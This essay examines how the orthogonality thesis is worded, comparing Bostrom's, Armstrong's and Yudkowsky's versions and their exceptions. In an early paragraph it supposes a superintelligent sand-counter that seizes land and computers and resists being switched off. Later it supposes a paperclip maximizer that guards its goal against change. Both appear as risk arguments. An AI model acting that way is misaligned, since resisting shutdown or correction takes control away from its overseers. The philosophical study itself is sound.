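# Strong, weak and modal formulations of the orthogonality thesis

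## What the orthogonality thesis says and where its wording is open

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent (anything that acts to achieve goals) can combine almost any degree of intelligence with almost any ultimate aim. A machine far more intelligent than any person might therefore care about nothing that people care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and he repeated it with small changes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often use the thesis as a premise.

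The thesis conflicts with the common expectation that intelligence brings wisdom and good will. Bostrom attributes this expectation to a narrow sample, since the only highly intelligent minds people know are human. He notes that the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind need not share any of the drives that evolution gave them. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong starts from the variety among gifted people: great scientists have been humanitarians, reactionaries and, in a few cases, killers. His list shows that high intelligence is compatible with many human goals, but it includes no goal as strange as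 counting sand.

### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is highly intelligent in this sense if it is good at getting what it wants, whatever that is. John Danaher, in the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), compares this with how economists use the word "rationality". For an economist, a person whose great wish is to count blades of grass is as rational as anyone else if they order their wishes consistently and act on them. Many philosophers would say that something has gone wrong with such a person.

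Bostrom deliberately leaves that dispute open. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a future Tuesday. Parfit may be right that this man is irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else. For the AI on Boracay, counting the sand is a final goal, while getting a boat, a microscope or a faster computer is an instrumental one. Danaher notes in his post that the 2014 book never defines "final goal". Armstrong offers a rough test for goals in general, which is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An observer could not use this test to tell which goals are final, because an AI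 that always ends up with more computers might want them for their own sake or to help it count the sand.

In Bostrom's paper, a superintelligent agent is one whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's. He pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. A superintelligent agent whose goal is to count grains of sand might therefore seize land and computers to check its total, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, without any ill will towards people.

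### Two sentences and a graph

Bostrom states the thesis in two sentences: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary ..."

The axes are those of a graph that Bostrom describes just before, with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and each point representing a possible agent. The row for counting the sand on Boracay runs from a machine that loses count after a few handfuls to a superintelligence that counts every grain on the island. Other rows hold agents whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi or to make people happy. On this picture, the thesis amounts to the claim that the graph has few blank areas, apart from some exceptions that he admits.

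*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the goals on the graph have no natural order. Nothing determines whether counting sand belongs above or below calculating pi, or what would lie halfway between them. To look for a trend, one would first have to choose a measurable feature of goals, such as how friendly they are to humans. The graph also doesn't show how common each kind of agent is, since a point marks only that such an agent could exist.

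Although Bostrom treats his two sentences as equivalent, "can freely vary" invites stronger readings than "could be combined". A combination need only be possible. Free variation may also mean that an agent's intelligence or goals can change without the other changing, so that the sand-counter would still want its count however intelligent it became. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, find the phrase ambiguous and describe a case where an agent's goals do change. An AI that depends on other powerful agents may rewrite its own goals so that they can trust its promises, and the changes it makes will depend on how intelligent it is. If they are right, goals and intelligence do not vary freely over the life of such a machine. The original combination is still possible, however, because they accept that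 an AI with no rivals to worry about would have no such reason to change. Armstrong declines to defend free variation "in any dynamical sense" and argues only that agents with the various goals can exist.

Bostrom seems to have had second thoughts about the wording on axes and free variation. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post that compares the paper with the book, quotes the later version, which drops that wording but keeps "could in principle be combined". Yet the book still speaks of "the independence of intelligence and motivation", and in a passage from it that Sarma and Hay quote in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Bostrom calls the two "independent variables". Sarma and Hay add that the independence is not complete, because a goal constrains the abilities an agent must have. A system for sorting family photographs, for example, needs computer vision but has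 little use for computer algebra. The sentence about combining better reflects what Bostrom defends, since in a footnote he confines the thesis to logical possibility and denies that it makes any goal easy to install.

### Four open places in the wording

Even the more careful sentence does not settle which goals and levels of intelligence it covers, what kind of possibility it asserts, what relation "combined" stands for, or which agents it is about. The table shows the AI on Boracay under each choice.

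| Wording | Reading | The claim about counting sand |
|---|---|---|
| "more or less any" | every goal at every level | Any mind, from the dimmest to the most capable, could have the count as its only final goal. |
| | most goals at most levels | Minds of most levels could have this goal, but perhaps not one too simple to represent a beach. |
| "could in principle" | free of contradiction | The idea of a superintelligence that wants only the count involves no contradiction. |
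| | allowed by the laws of nature | Such a machine could exist in our universe. |
| | within human power | Engineers able to build a superintelligence could build this one. |
| "combined" | able to coexist | At least one superintelligent sand-counter is possible, however rare. |
| | costless to combine | Making a superintelligence want the count adds no difficulty to that of working out how to count the grains. |
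| | statistically unrelated | News that a machine is superintelligent makes it no more and no less likely that it wants to count sand. |
| "possible agents" | all possible agents | The designs to consider include ones that need unlimited computing power. |
| | physically possible agents | Only sand-counters that could run on real hardware matter. |
| | agents people might build | Only sand-counters that might come out of a human project matter. |

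One choice from each group gives 54 versions of the thesis, many of which come to the same thing.

Danaher takes the phrase "more or less any" to allow for particular exceptions, such as an AI whose final goal is to become stupid. Miller and colleagues read it more loosely, as a sign that the thesis describes what one should typically expect to be possible. A critic could challenge the thesis on Danaher's reading with one new counterexample, but would need many on the looser reading. Counting grains of sand is a simple goal that makes no reference to the agent's own mind, so the thesis covers it on either reading. Armstrong notes that one can always make an agent stupider, so the substance of the thesis is its claim about highly intelligent agents.

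The phrase "could in principle" has at least two readings. In ordinary speech, a tunnel under the Atlantic is possible in principle because no law of nature forbids it. Philosophers also use a looser standard, logical possibility, which rules out only contradictions and so allows even a perpetual motion machine. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, finds the main ambiguity of the thesis here. She suggests that an agent may exist, in the mathematician's sense, for every pairing of intelligence and goal, while some pairings are much more natural and likely than others. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on AI governance, uses the looser standard, on which a highly intelligent system can have catastrophic goals "without contradiction". Armstrong wants more than that, and asks whether a superintelligence with a given goal can exist in theory, whether it could exist in our universe,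 and whether people could build it, assuming they could build an AI at all.

The word **"combined"** can mean that intelligence and goals can be paired in any way, or that the two are uncorrelated. Human height and weight show the difference. No pairing of height and weight is contradictory, and people with very unusual proportions exist, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Similarly, a superintelligent sand-counter might be possible even if high intelligence made such goals very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the thesis's name for encouraging confusion between these readings, because many people hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated".

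Recent papers also shift between stronger and weaker versions of the thesis. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) first describes it as saying roughly that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, then explains this as meaning that a very capable system is not guaranteed to have any particular goal. The explanation is weaker than the description, because it allows a strong tendency toward particular goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses a much stronger version, equating the thesis with an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The paper rejects this because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That is a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are neatly separate in animals, but it does not rule out a designed machine that counts sand, so it does not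 refute the weaker claim that high intelligence can coexist with such a goal.

The phrase "possible agents" leaves open which population of agents the thesis covers. Bostrom writes of "possible artificial intellects" in his abstract and of "a logically possible artificial agent" when he describes the graph. If the thesis claims only that high intelligence and any given goal can coexist, choosing a population adds nothing to choosing a kind of possibility, since calling a superintelligent sand-counter physically possible just means that there is one among the physically possible agents. If the thesis claims a statistical relation, the population matters, because a proportion has to be a proportion of something. Sand-counters might be as common as philanthropists among all possible designs but almost unheard of among the AIs that people build, since few people want sand counted. Armstrong expects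 the first AIs to come from a specific team using specific methods, which will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal such as sand-counting would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is also a claim about the AIs people might build, and it counts against reading him as saying that goals have no bearing on what is likely.

### "Strong" and "weak"

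Writers often distinguish a strong version of the thesis from a weak one, but they do not all define the two in the same way. The most widely used contrast comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Orthogonality Thesis* on the explanatory website Arbital. His weak form says that, for any goal an agent could work towards effectively if someone paid it to, some possible agent pursues that goal. His strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in any way. *The Obliqueness Thesis* uses the same labels.

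Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" to distinguish claims about environments. Their strong thesis holds that intelligence and goals are compatible in every environment, and their weak thesis that they are compatible in at least one. Armstrong calls the claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals "still weaker", but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds it more natural to read this as a bold statistical claim. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, argues against the prediction that arbitrary simple goals will survive training, self-modification and competition. That argument could succeed without affecting Yudkowsky's strong form, but the essay also contends that a highly intelligent agent needs extra computation to pursue a crude goal, which does bear on the strong form.

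From here on, this report uses "weak thesis" and "strong thesis" only in Yudkowsky's senses. The weak thesis is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent of arbitrarily high intelligence pursues it. A goal is tractable if a capable agent could find effective actions for achieving it when paid to do so. The strong thesis is that such an agent involves no difficulty or complication beyond working out how to achieve the goal. The report describes claims about every environment, or about which goals survive training and competition, without labelling them weak or strong.

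## What "more or less any" leaves out

No leading defender of the thesis believes that every goal can be combined with every level of intelligence. Bostrom uses "more or less any" twice in one sentence, Yudkowsky limits his weak thesis to tractable goals, and Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Each names particular exceptions, and these determine how strong the remaining thesis is.

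### Goals too big for the mind that holds them

Bostrom starts with very simple minds. Storing a goal takes memory, and an elaborate goal takes a lot of it. A vacuum-cleaning robot can store the goal of a clean floor, but it may not have enough memory for the goal of running a hospital fairly, which involves patients, staff and some idea of fairness.

He adds that having a goal takes more than storing it. A chess program with the text of a peace treaty on its disk does not have peace as a goal. For an agent to have a goal, the goal may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes", so that the agent uses it when choosing what to do. This takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. The condition would therefore exclude agents that can store a goal but can't work out which of their options would serve it.

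Armstrong excludes excessively complex goals at every level of intelligence. If a goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, the agent can't function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. A bigger mind can handle more complex goals, but some will always be too complex. Bostrom points out that even when an agent can handle a goal, it has a reason to delete any part that takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever affect a decision.

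Armstrong sets simple minds aside because one can always make an agent stupider, but an agent that loses enough memory may also lose a complex goal, such as one of Bostrom's hospital-sized goals. This matters little to anyone worried about superintelligence. Armstrong goes on to defend the claim that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and "do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence". He keeps "more or less" even after listing these exceptions, which leaves room for others.

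### Goals that refer to the agent

The best-known exception is the desire to be stupid. Bostrom observes that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon stop being intelligent if it can modify itself. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent, since every improvement would have taken it further from its goal. Miller and colleagues list the case as an exception even to the modest claim that a goal and a level of intelligence are compatible in at least one environment.

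A wish to be stupid does not seem to rule out superintelligence. Bostrom limits the problem to minds that can modify themselves, and a superintelligence that could neither change its own code nor get anyone else to change it would stay intelligent against its wishes. Its designers could also have built it at full strength, so that it never had to improve itself. And since Armstrong asks only whether such agents can exist, one that made itself stupid after a few hours would still count, because for those hours it combined brilliance with the wish to be stupid. The wish is a clear exception only to the claim that the combination could last.

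Armstrong excludes every goal that intrinsically refers to the agent's own intelligence, whether directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, such as the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be much less efficient. This rule is broader than it needs to be, because it covers the final goal of becoming as intelligent as possible, which suits a highly intelligent agent well. It also misses some troublesome cases. The goal of pleasing one's owner doesn't mention intelligence, but a machine with only that goal will have reason to make itself duller if its owner wants a duller machine.

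Because of the word "intrinsically", the thesis still covers the many agents that value intelligence only as a means to other goals. Most goals give an agent some instrumental reason to become more intelligent. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. It increases its own intelligence only because a smarter machine can make more paperclips.

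Armstrong's most unusual example comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules that a machine could apply to prove statements of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. If an agent's mathematical reasoning amounts to such a system, the agent can never prove a particular statement, called its Gödel statement. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Becoming that being does not help, because the being cannot prove its own Gödel statement. If the agent becomes more intelligent still, its goal refers to an even smarter version of itself and so to a different statement.

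Armstrong calls motivations like this one "mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence". The target changes whenever the agent's intelligence does, so there is no single goal to pair with both low and high intelligence. This is a better reason for excluding the goal than its unattainability, which can't be enough for him because he accepts unattainable goals elsewhere in the paper.

A self-referential goal need not involve intelligence. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. This goal passes Armstrong's test. But an agent whose only goal was to replace its own goal with another would lose that goal about as quickly as the first agent loses its intelligence.

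The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström examines such cases at more length in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). Self-referential contradictions are one of the paper's four lines of criticism of Bostrom's two theses and the related work of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Häggström judges the criticisms "far from conclusive". He explains in the introduction that the theses are not precise as mathematical theorems are, and that he wants to find out how widely they apply, not to show that they are wrong or useless. A single self-referential counterexample would refute a theorem, but when a thesis includes the words "more or less", it mostly helps to show where the thesis stops holding.

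Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals that prescribe a way of thinking. His Arbital article describes the thesis as "not literally, absolutely universal" because someone could define a goal such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. An agent that simply wants paperclips could fill a warehouse with them and still not achieve this goal. Most goals specify a result and let the agent choose the means, so the same planning ability can serve many of them. A goal that also dictates the reasoning takes that freedom away. For example, a superb planner could not use its skill if its goal were to count the sand on Boracay without ever planning more than one step ahead. Miller and colleagues make a similar exception when they argue that almost any agent would gain by becoming more rational. An agent might not gain if its final goal is partly to be irrational.

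Some agent designs can pursue only certain kinds of goals. The Arbital article gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make this agent want large diamonds to exist, regardless of what its sensors showed. Yudkowsky does not count this as an exception to the thesis, because his claim requires only that some design can pursue each goal.

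### Goals that nobody could achieve

Yudkowsky and Armstrong disagree about impossible goals. The Arbital article gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Nobody could work out how to do this, even if rich aliens offered to pay for it, so the goal is not tractable and the thesis doesn't cover it. The tractability condition also excludes some goals that are logically consistent but hopelessly hard, such as controlling a scrambled digest of the quantum state of the universe.

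Armstrong accepts even logically impossible goals. In a footnote he imagines an AI that wants to disprove modus ponens (the rule for inferring B from A and "if A, then B") within classical logic. The AI would quickly realize that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

Armstrong asks whether an agent can have a given goal, and Yudkowsky asks whether it can pursue that goal effectively. No action brings anyone closer to having a number of apples that is both even and odd, so a genius and a fool with this goal would do equally badly, and it makes little sense to say that the genius pursues it well. However, Armstrong's more permissive rule is safer for predicting what an AI would do. A superintelligence determined to disprove modus ponens might want every computer on Earth for the search, and people would suffer from this just as much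 as if the proof were possible.

### Whether the exceptions empty the thesis

As the list of exceptions grows, readers may suspect that defenders will add to it whenever a counterexample turns up. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Yudkowsky's article, turns this suspicion into a dilemma about the word "goal".

Geraschenko's test case is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such an agent would pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B, ending up with what it started with and less money. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. No utility function can describe these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Defenders of the thesis had told Geraschenko that circular preferences do not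 count as goals, and he wanted to know what else doesn't count.

If "goal" covers everything that our current understanding of intelligence does not rule out, the thesis amounts to a guess that we will find no further restrictions. Geraschenko thinks this guess is probably wrong. He suspects that an agent that understood ideas such as symmetry would have to give up some goals that now look acceptable. If "goal" means whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is the tautology that powerful agents can have the goals they can have, and it distracts people from finding out which goals those are.

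Geraschenko is also unconvinced by the argument that the space of possible minds is so vast that it must contain minds with almost any goal. By the same reasoning, some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet a theorem shows that none does. He expects that there could be similar theorems about minds, showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

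Yudkowsky replied in the same thread. He conceded that the size of the space of minds, taken as a complete argument, would also support circular preferences. He values it mainly as a corrective for people who expect all AIs to want the same thing. For a fuller case he relies on later arguments, starting with one about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would judge its effects by the values he already has. Presumably this argument does not support circular preferences because an agent that has them cannot consistently rank the futures it is choosing between. Yudkowsky also doubted that excluding circular preferences matters. Every argument he knows that depends on the thesis still works if one considers only agents without them, because both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer should still be possible.

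The reply deals well with circular preferences, but it doesn't rule out other restrictions. Geraschenko agreed that it is unreasonable to expect all AIs to converge on one goal, but pointed out that there are positions between that expectation and the thesis.

The charge of tautology is easier to answer. One can settle what counts as a goal before asking which goals capable agents can have. For example, a goal might be any consistent ranking of outcomes that has a description of manageable length and does not refer to the agent's own workings. One can then exclude circular preferences because they make planning impossible, without knowing what superintelligences want. A thesis about goals in this sense could turn out to be false, so it isn't a tautology. The Arbital article similarly limits tractability to the search for actions in the outside world. If a paperclip maximizer had special difficulty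 ensuring that it would keep wanting paperclips, Yudkowsky would count this as evidence against the thesis rather than declare the goal intractable.

Another of Geraschenko's cases shows that such a definition is still incomplete. Early chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Geraschenko asks why an agent can have the goal of maximizing paperclips if it can't have the goal of maximizing phlogiston. A machine that learned that static electricity can hold papers together might have to decide whether an electric charge counts as a paperclip. Yudkowsky saw no difference between the two cases, and compared them with the problem of an AI that considers only theories based on classical atoms. An agent's goal may therefore become unclear as its picture of the world improves, even if the goal was consistent to begin with.

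In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Lincoln Cannon argues that the constraints on the thesis are strong because they exclude so many goals. Bostrom called them "weak" in his 2012 paper but dropped the word in his 2014 book. Cannon says that limits on an agent's memory and processing power rule out innumerable goals it could never comprehend, and that logic and physics rule out innumerable others that would undermine themselves over time. Bostrom says that such qualifications must not obscure his basic point, but Cannon thinks that, strictly speaking, they defeat it. He would keep a more modest claim, that the goals of possible minds vary much more than our experience of humans and animals would lead us to imagine. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* considers the same qualifications and sides with Bostrom, arguing that they don't detract from the larger point.

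### Three exact versions

Defining "more or less any" resolves part of this disagreement. The phrase allows at least three versions of the thesis, some easier to refute than others.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | For every goal and every level of intelligence, some possible agent combines the two. | One goal and one level that cannot go together. |
| Restricted | For every goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's intelligence, some possible highly intelligent agent has that goal. | One such goal that no highly intelligent agent could have. |
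| Majority | Under a stated way of weighting goals, some possible highly intelligent agent has each of, say, the top 99 per cent by weight. | Proof that the impossible goals carry more than 1 per cent of the weight. |

The universal version is false, as Armstrong says, because a tiny mind cannot hold the goal of running a hospital. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes close to this version when it describes the thesis as allowing an intelligent agent to pursue any goal, "no matter how trivial or bizarre". Refuting the universal version does not refute the restricted version, which is close to what Armstrong defends. Cannon's complaint about "indefinitely large swaths" of impossible goals applies mainly to the majority version.

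The majority version is not a definite claim until someone chooses how to weight the goals. Suppose that a goal is a string of ones and zeros and that an agent has room for ten digits. There are 2 strings of length one, 4 of length two and so on up to 1,024 of length ten, so 2,046 goals fit. Infinitely many longer goals do not, so by simple counting the agent can hold almost none of the possible goals. Now suppose that simpler goals get more weight, with strings of length one sharing half of the total, those of length two a quarter, those of length three an eighth, and so on. The goals too long for the agent then share only 1/1,024 of the weight, or about 0.1%. Cannon is right under simple counting, and Bostrom's word "weak" is fair if simpler goals get more weight.

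Neither figure shows whether the missing goals matter. Consider the goals of making exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three and so on, and suppose someone proved that no superintelligence could have the odd-numbered ones. Half of any long run of these goals would be ruled out, but people would be no safer, because a machine that aims to make exactly a trillion paperclips is as dangerous as one that aims to make a trillion and one. A proof that ruled out only the goal of looking after people's welfare would change the count by almost nothing, yet it would be terrible news for anyone hoping to build a benevolent superintelligence.

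Most of the exceptions that Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky list do little harm to the thesis. They are goals that would take planets to write down, goals that shift or destroy themselves, and goals that tie the agent to a strange way of thinking. None of these exceptions rules out counting sand or making paperclips. A future restriction of the kind Geraschenko expects would be a serious problem for the thesis if it ruled out goals like these, but a minor one if it ruled out only contrived goals.

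### The highest levels of intelligence

"More or less any" also qualifies the levels of intelligence. If the thesis held at every level except the very highest, it would cover almost the whole range but might fail for the machines people fear most. Yudkowsky's version leaves no such gap, since it covers arbitrarily intelligent agents. Armstrong speaks only of high intelligence and doesn't specify how high.

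When Armstrong's argument appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter described how such a gap might arise. Perhaps an agent can improve itself beyond some threshold only if it has a philosophical ability, a talent for solving confusing problems that no one can easily formalize. If that ability also reliably led agents to conclude that one particular goal is the right one to have, all agents above the threshold would share that goal.

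The objection works only if the ability is essential to intelligence above the threshold, not just to reaching it. If an agent needs the ability only to improve itself, engineers or another AI could in principle build a machine above the threshold that lacks it and wants only to count sand. The ability would also have to change what the agent wants, not just help it get what it wants. A sand-counter with great philosophical talent might use that talent to decide exactly what counts as a grain and still want only to count sand.

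## Conceivable, logically possible and metaphysically possible combinations

None of the usual exceptions rules out the goal of counting sand, but whether a superintelligence "could in principle" have it still depends on which kind of possibility is meant. Such a machine is conceivable if people can imagine it, logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and metaphysically possible if it could really have existed, in the sense that someone who became a philosopher could have become a musician.

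Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI that wants sand counted, and he confines his thesis to logical possibility in a footnote. He adds there that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal need not be easy in practice, "even if we knew how to construct the intelligence part". Years of failed attempts to make an AI want sand counted would therefore not be evidence against his thesis. But such a modest thesis also supports weaker conclusions, because a machine might be unable to exist even if its description contains no contradiction.

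### Three kinds of possibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007, revised 2023), something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Metaphysical possibility is harder to define. On the traditional account, something is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world, a complete way things might have been. A spaceship that travels faster than light is physically impossible, but many philosophers think the laws of nature could have been different, and that such a spaceship is therefore metaphysically possible.

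The entry pictures the three kinds of possibility as nested ovals, with physical possibility innermost, then metaphysical, then logical. Building a superintelligent sand-counter would show that it is possible in all three senses, and finding a contradiction in the idea would show that it is possible in none. Bostrom's footnote claims only that the sand-counter is logically possible. Some philosophers distinguish fewer kinds. David Chalmers holds that logical and metaphysical possibility coincide, while Sydney Shoemaker holds that metaphysical and physical possibility do, so for Shoemaker, whether a sand-counter could have existed depends on the actual laws of nature.

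Strict logic rules out very little. A married bachelor breaks no law of logic without the definition of "bachelor", which is why the entry classes this as a conceptual impossibility. Bostrom's claim is only interesting if it takes account of what the words mean. His definition of intelligence sets no limits on an agent's ends, so a superintelligence that wants only to count sand involves no conceptual contradiction either.

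A philosopher could define intelligence as requiring sensible ends, which would make an intelligent agent with senseless ends a contradiction. Arbital replies that an agent able to build Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star to capture its energy) could do so whether or not people called it intelligent. The logical possibility of combining intelligence with senseless ends is therefore easy to defend, but mostly because of how Bostrom uses the word "intelligence".

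### Water without hydrogen

The best-known cases of things that seem possible but are not come from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. People identified water by its look, feel and taste long before chemists discovered that it is H2O. Kripke imagines a liquid that resembles water in all these ways but has a completely different atomic structure. He thinks we would call it "fool's water", as we call iron pyrites fool's gold, even when describing a world where it filled the lakes. If he is right, water could not have lacked hydrogen. Yet no one could find a contradiction in the idea of water without hydrogen just by reflecting on the word "water", and people who knew no chemistry could easily imagine it.

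Kripke also mentions the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Nobody had proved it when he gave his lectures, so people could say that it might be true or might be false, but only in the sense that they didn't know which. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, so a flat map that needed five colours had always been impossible, even when nobody could say why.

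Given such cases, philosophers disagree about how much imagination can show about what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes Stephen Yablo's view that imagining a world in which a claim seems true is evidence that the claim is possible, though this evidence can mislead, as eyesight can. Chalmers defends the stronger view that conceiving of something guarantees that it is possible if three conditions hold. First, no better reasoning could undermine the conception. Second, the person has coherently imagined a situation in which the claim is true, and hasn't merely failed to rule it out. Third, the person treats the situation as a way our own world might turn out to be. On this account, someone who imagines lakes full of a different liquid has imagined a real possibility and is mistaken only in calling the liquid water.

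Chalmers's critics doubt that people ever reason well enough to meet his first condition. Peter van Inwagen is even more sceptical. He compares judgements about possibility with eyesight, which is less reliable for distant objects. He thinks we can trust our judgement that the couch could have been on the other side of the room, but should withhold judgement about cases far outside ordinary experience.

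A superintelligent sand-counter is a distant case by this standard. Most people who imagine one probably picture a machine moving along a beach and suppose that it is brilliant, without picturing the workings that would make it so. They could picture the same thing even if high intelligence always destroyed the desire to count sand. On Yablo's view, the picture gives some evidence that such a machine is possible, but it falls well short of what Chalmers requires.

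Kripke's example about water suggests how a critic might challenge the thesis. Suppose scientists discovered that intelligence, like water, has a hidden nature, and that this nature includes concern for other minds. A brilliant planner that wanted only to count grains of sand would then not really be intelligent, but it would still be dangerous to anyone in its way, because it would plan better than they could. Bostrom's definition also leaves no room for such a discovery, because it counts anything with the relevant skill as intelligent. To rule out the dangerous machine, a critic would need an impossibility more like that of the five-colour map, which doesn't depend on what things are called.

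### The size of the space of minds

The size of the space of possible minds is another reason, besides imagination, to think that a superintelligent sand-counter is possible. Yudkowsky lists this argument first. He asks readers to consider minds that can be described in a million bits, about 125 kilobytes. There are 2^1,000,000 such descriptions, a number with 301,030 digits. The claim that no mind wants only to count sand has to hold for all of them, so a single exception would refute it.

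If each description independently had one chance in 10^300,000 of specifying a superintelligent sand-counter, one would still expect about 10^1,030 of them to do so. But the calculation fails if the chance is zero, as it would be if there were a theorem about minds like the one Geraschenko mentions about prime factorizations.

Yudkowsky tests the argument by asking whether it also shows that some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5, since the space of minds is just as large. He accepts that some possible minds might have this belief, but one might still expect them to be weak, to have other defects, to be harder to specify or to be unlikely to occur in reality. Someone who finds the desire for paperclips as strange as the belief that 2 + 2 = 5 could expect the same of minds that want paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that, for such a person, the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of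 the thesis.

The ultraweak version seems to be that some possible mind has a given goal, such as counting sand. The weak thesis also requires that such an agent can be arbitrarily intelligent. A machine too unintelligent to keep count would satisfy the ultraweak version, so the size of the space of minds gives almost no support to the claim that a superintelligence could want only to count sand.

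### Why wanting sand differs from getting sums wrong

A machine could easily print "5" whenever someone typed "2 + 2", but a machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 and reasoned from that belief would run into contradictions. It could still reach 4 by adding ones, so it would have to conclude that 4 = 5. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number makes that number equal to 0. The machine could then conclude that a beach has no grains of sand, or a trillion. To count correctly, it would need to keep the false belief out of its calculations.

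Wanting sand counted causes no such trouble. Yudkowsky observes that preferences are not properties of the material world ("there is no tiny >P among the quarks", where >P stands for "is better than"), so one can change what an agent prefers without changing how it predicts quarks. Some people argue instead that preferences have causes, and that different causes would produce different preferences. He points out that the same is true of the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, so this argument supports only the ultraweak version.

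Another difference concerns what an agent needs to be effective. An AI that wants paperclips can see as clearly as anyone that physics helps it make more of them, so it can do science as well as an AI that wants people to be happy. Nobody has a similar argument that a physicist who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 is at no disadvantage.

Goals also differ from beliefs in how they respond to evidence. Much as Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill, someone who thinks the sky is green might refuse a pill that would make them think it is blue, because they would expect the new belief to be false. However, a mind that understands how its sensors work has a reason to look up and correct its belief. A paperclip maximizer has no corresponding reason to let a sensor reading change its goal, since it would expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips.

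Yudkowsky's last difference is that people can write down working designs for agents whose goals can be freely chosen, but he knows of no straightforward and otherwise effective design that lets the designer freely choose what 2 + 2 equals. This is his strongest reason, because anyone can check the designs without first agreeing about the nature of preferences.

### Formulas that accept any goal

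The best-known design of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) traces it to a 2000 paper by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out the formula. In each cycle the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers roughly every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments get more weight. The agent adjusts these weights as evidence comes in, finds the plan with the highest expected total of future rewards, and takes the first step of that plan. Later rewards count for less.

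Suppose only two environments fit the evidence, and their programs are 10 and 13 bits long. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. In the first environment, digging on the left brings a reward of 1 and digging on the right brings nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. Digging on the left therefore has an expected reward of 8/9, against 1/9 for the right, so AIXI digs on the left. The calculation is the same whether the reward is for sand, paperclips or kindness.

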